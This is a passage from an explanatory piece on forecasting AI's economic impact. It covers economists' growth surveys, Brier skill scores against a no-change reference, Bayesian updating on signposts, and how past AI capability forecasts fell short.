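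The economists expect strikingly little from even the most capable AI. Growth of 3.3% instead of 2.0% for five years would leave output about 6.5% higher. The earlier section on bottlenecks defined low impact as at most 10% of extra output, so by that standard rapid progress would still have a low economic impact in 2030. If growth then moved steadily towards the later forecasts, the gap in output would reach about 40% by 2050, well above that threshold.

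The economists explained their forecasts mainly by slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. But they were very unsure. If AI progressed rapidly, their median range for annual growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it. AI experts had a higher central forecast for that period, 5.3%.

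Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of variation in the economists' growth forecasts. For 2025–2029, disagreement about how AI of a given capability would affect growth accounted for 16% of the total variation, while disagreement about how capable AI would become accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

The calculation behind this finding combined slow and moderate progress, so it cannot show disagreement over which of those two is more likely, and economists may have interpreted the same description differently. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but people willing to spend a day on it may still differ from those who declined.

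### Scoring forecasts against no change

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for yes-or-no questions. The score for one question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A score means little by itself, since some questions are easy. Forecasters therefore calculate skill relative to a reference forecast:

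skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the reference, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse. Weather forecasters often use "tomorrow will be like today" as the reference. For AI, the reference can be a no-change scenario, in which every measure stays near its baseline and each large change has a small probability, here 10%. The outcomes below are invented.

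| Event by the end of 2030 | Forecaster | No-change reference | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's time horizon doubles at least twice | 90% | 10% | Yes |
| More than a third of UK firms use AI | 80% | 10% | Yes |
| UK productivity growth rises by over 0.5 points | 40% | 10% | No |
| UK unemployment passes 8% | 30% | 10% | No |

The forecaster's Brier score is 0.075 and the reference's is 0.41, so the skill is 0.82. But on the last two questions, the forecaster scores 0.125 and the reference 0.01, which is a skill of −11.5. Assuming no change worked much better than the forecaster's predictions for the economy, which the overall figure doesn't show. Forecasts of capability, adoption and economic effects should therefore have separate scores.

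The same comparison works for forecasts of quantities. In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Since a record cannot fall, the experts' forecast was then bound to be closer to the year-end figure than a forecast of no change from the baseline.

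A single resolved forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If someone gives low impact a 10% chance and it happens, the Brier score is a poor 0.81, but events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Judging the forecaster takes many questions, but the outcomes of questions about AI tend to be correlated. If one new model breaks ten records, the forecasts about those records are closer to one independent test than to ten.

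### Updating on a signpost

Forecasters don't have to wait until 2030 to revise their probabilities. Suppose that a planner gives low impact a 30% chance and chooses a signpost, for example that a third of large insurers let AI settle most claims by mid-2028. She thinks this would happen in 20% of low-impact futures and 60% of the others. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.06 ÷ 0.48 = 12.5%

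If the date passes without it, the chance of low impact rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.52, or about 46%. The planner should calculate both results in advance. For a planner at the benefits agency, seeing it by the date would not change the decision, because she already favoured the full bet on AI at a 70% chance of large impact. Not seeing it would lower that chance to 54% and make the staged plan the best choice.

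It's easy to count the same evidence twice. A second, independent signpost with the same likelihoods would lower the chance of low impact from 12.5% to 4.5%. But if the second signpost is increased AI spending by insurers, it largely repeats the first, and the planner should barely change her estimate.

### The track record so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks and shorter-term developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups had underestimated AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI later achieved on three tests.

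| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On the three tests, the experts gave the actual results 2 to 3.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. It would be strong evidence, about 17 to 1, if the tests were independent, but it is much weaker because the same advances in language models raised all three scores.

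Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most had again been too low. Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

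The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

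AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Some revenue forecasts were also too high, probably including his own median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Todd's review covers one short period of unusually fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to include. He had argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, so the conclusion supports his existing view, though he is open about his own misses. The 2022 tournament, which began before ChatGPT existed, supports the same conclusion. Together they are good evidence that forecasters who rely on past trends tend to underestimate how well AI will do on tests. Someone who forecasts a plateau today should explain why their forecast won't also prove too low.

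### Whether capability errors refute low economic impact

These errors count heavily against forecasts that AI would stay weak, but much less against forecasts that capable AI will change the economy slowly. Even if the economists in the growth survey became certain of rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%.

The errors are still somewhat relevant to the economy, because forecasters also underestimated use and revenue, which link capability to output. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, roughly the level of November 2024, but the actual figure was 5.7%. That forecast was no more accurate than assuming no change. But combined revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output, so forecasters could be far off on revenue without being far off on growth.

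The lack of visible economic effects so far does not support the view that AI will have a low impact. Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now. If an observation is about equally likely whether AI's eventual impact is small or large, Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. A continued lack of visible effects in 2032 would be much stronger evidence, since many people who predict large effects expect to see them by then.

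Forecasts of economic growth are also harder to score than forecasts of test results. A recession could hide a real gain from AI, and a boom in building data centres could raise growth before anyone uses AI productively. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting a small effect should state in advance how to separate AI's effect from other causes, for example by comparing industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't.

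### Changing the definition afterwards

The low-impact scenario can't be tested if its supporters can redefine low impact after seeing the results. Suppose the insurers hand most of their claims to AI. The planner's probability of low impact should fall from 30% to 12.5%. But a colleague says that settling claims was always routine work and that "real" impact means replacing managers. He has in effect raised the signpost's likelihood under low impact from 20% to 60%, the same as under large impact, so his probability stays at 30%. If he does this with every signpost, none of them can change his probability.

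People who expect large effects can also defend their forecast if growth stays flat, by saying that official statistics miss the benefits or that the transformation will come five years later. Either could be true. Free medical advice, for instance, hardly shows up in measured output. But a forecaster who thinks the statistics miss something should name a better measure before the results arrive.

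In a panel vote, the standard can shift without anyone intending it. LEAP's panellists will judge in 2030 which description fits best, and by then they may take for granted abilities that would have amazed them in 2025. The institute could test for this by giving some panellists a fixed set of tasks for each description and asking whether AI can do them.

Sometimes a definition has to change because a survey ends or a test runs out of hard questions. The old forecast should then stay on the record beside the new one, as with a revised scenario. If the old question is now impossible to answer, it should count as unresolved, whichever side that favours.
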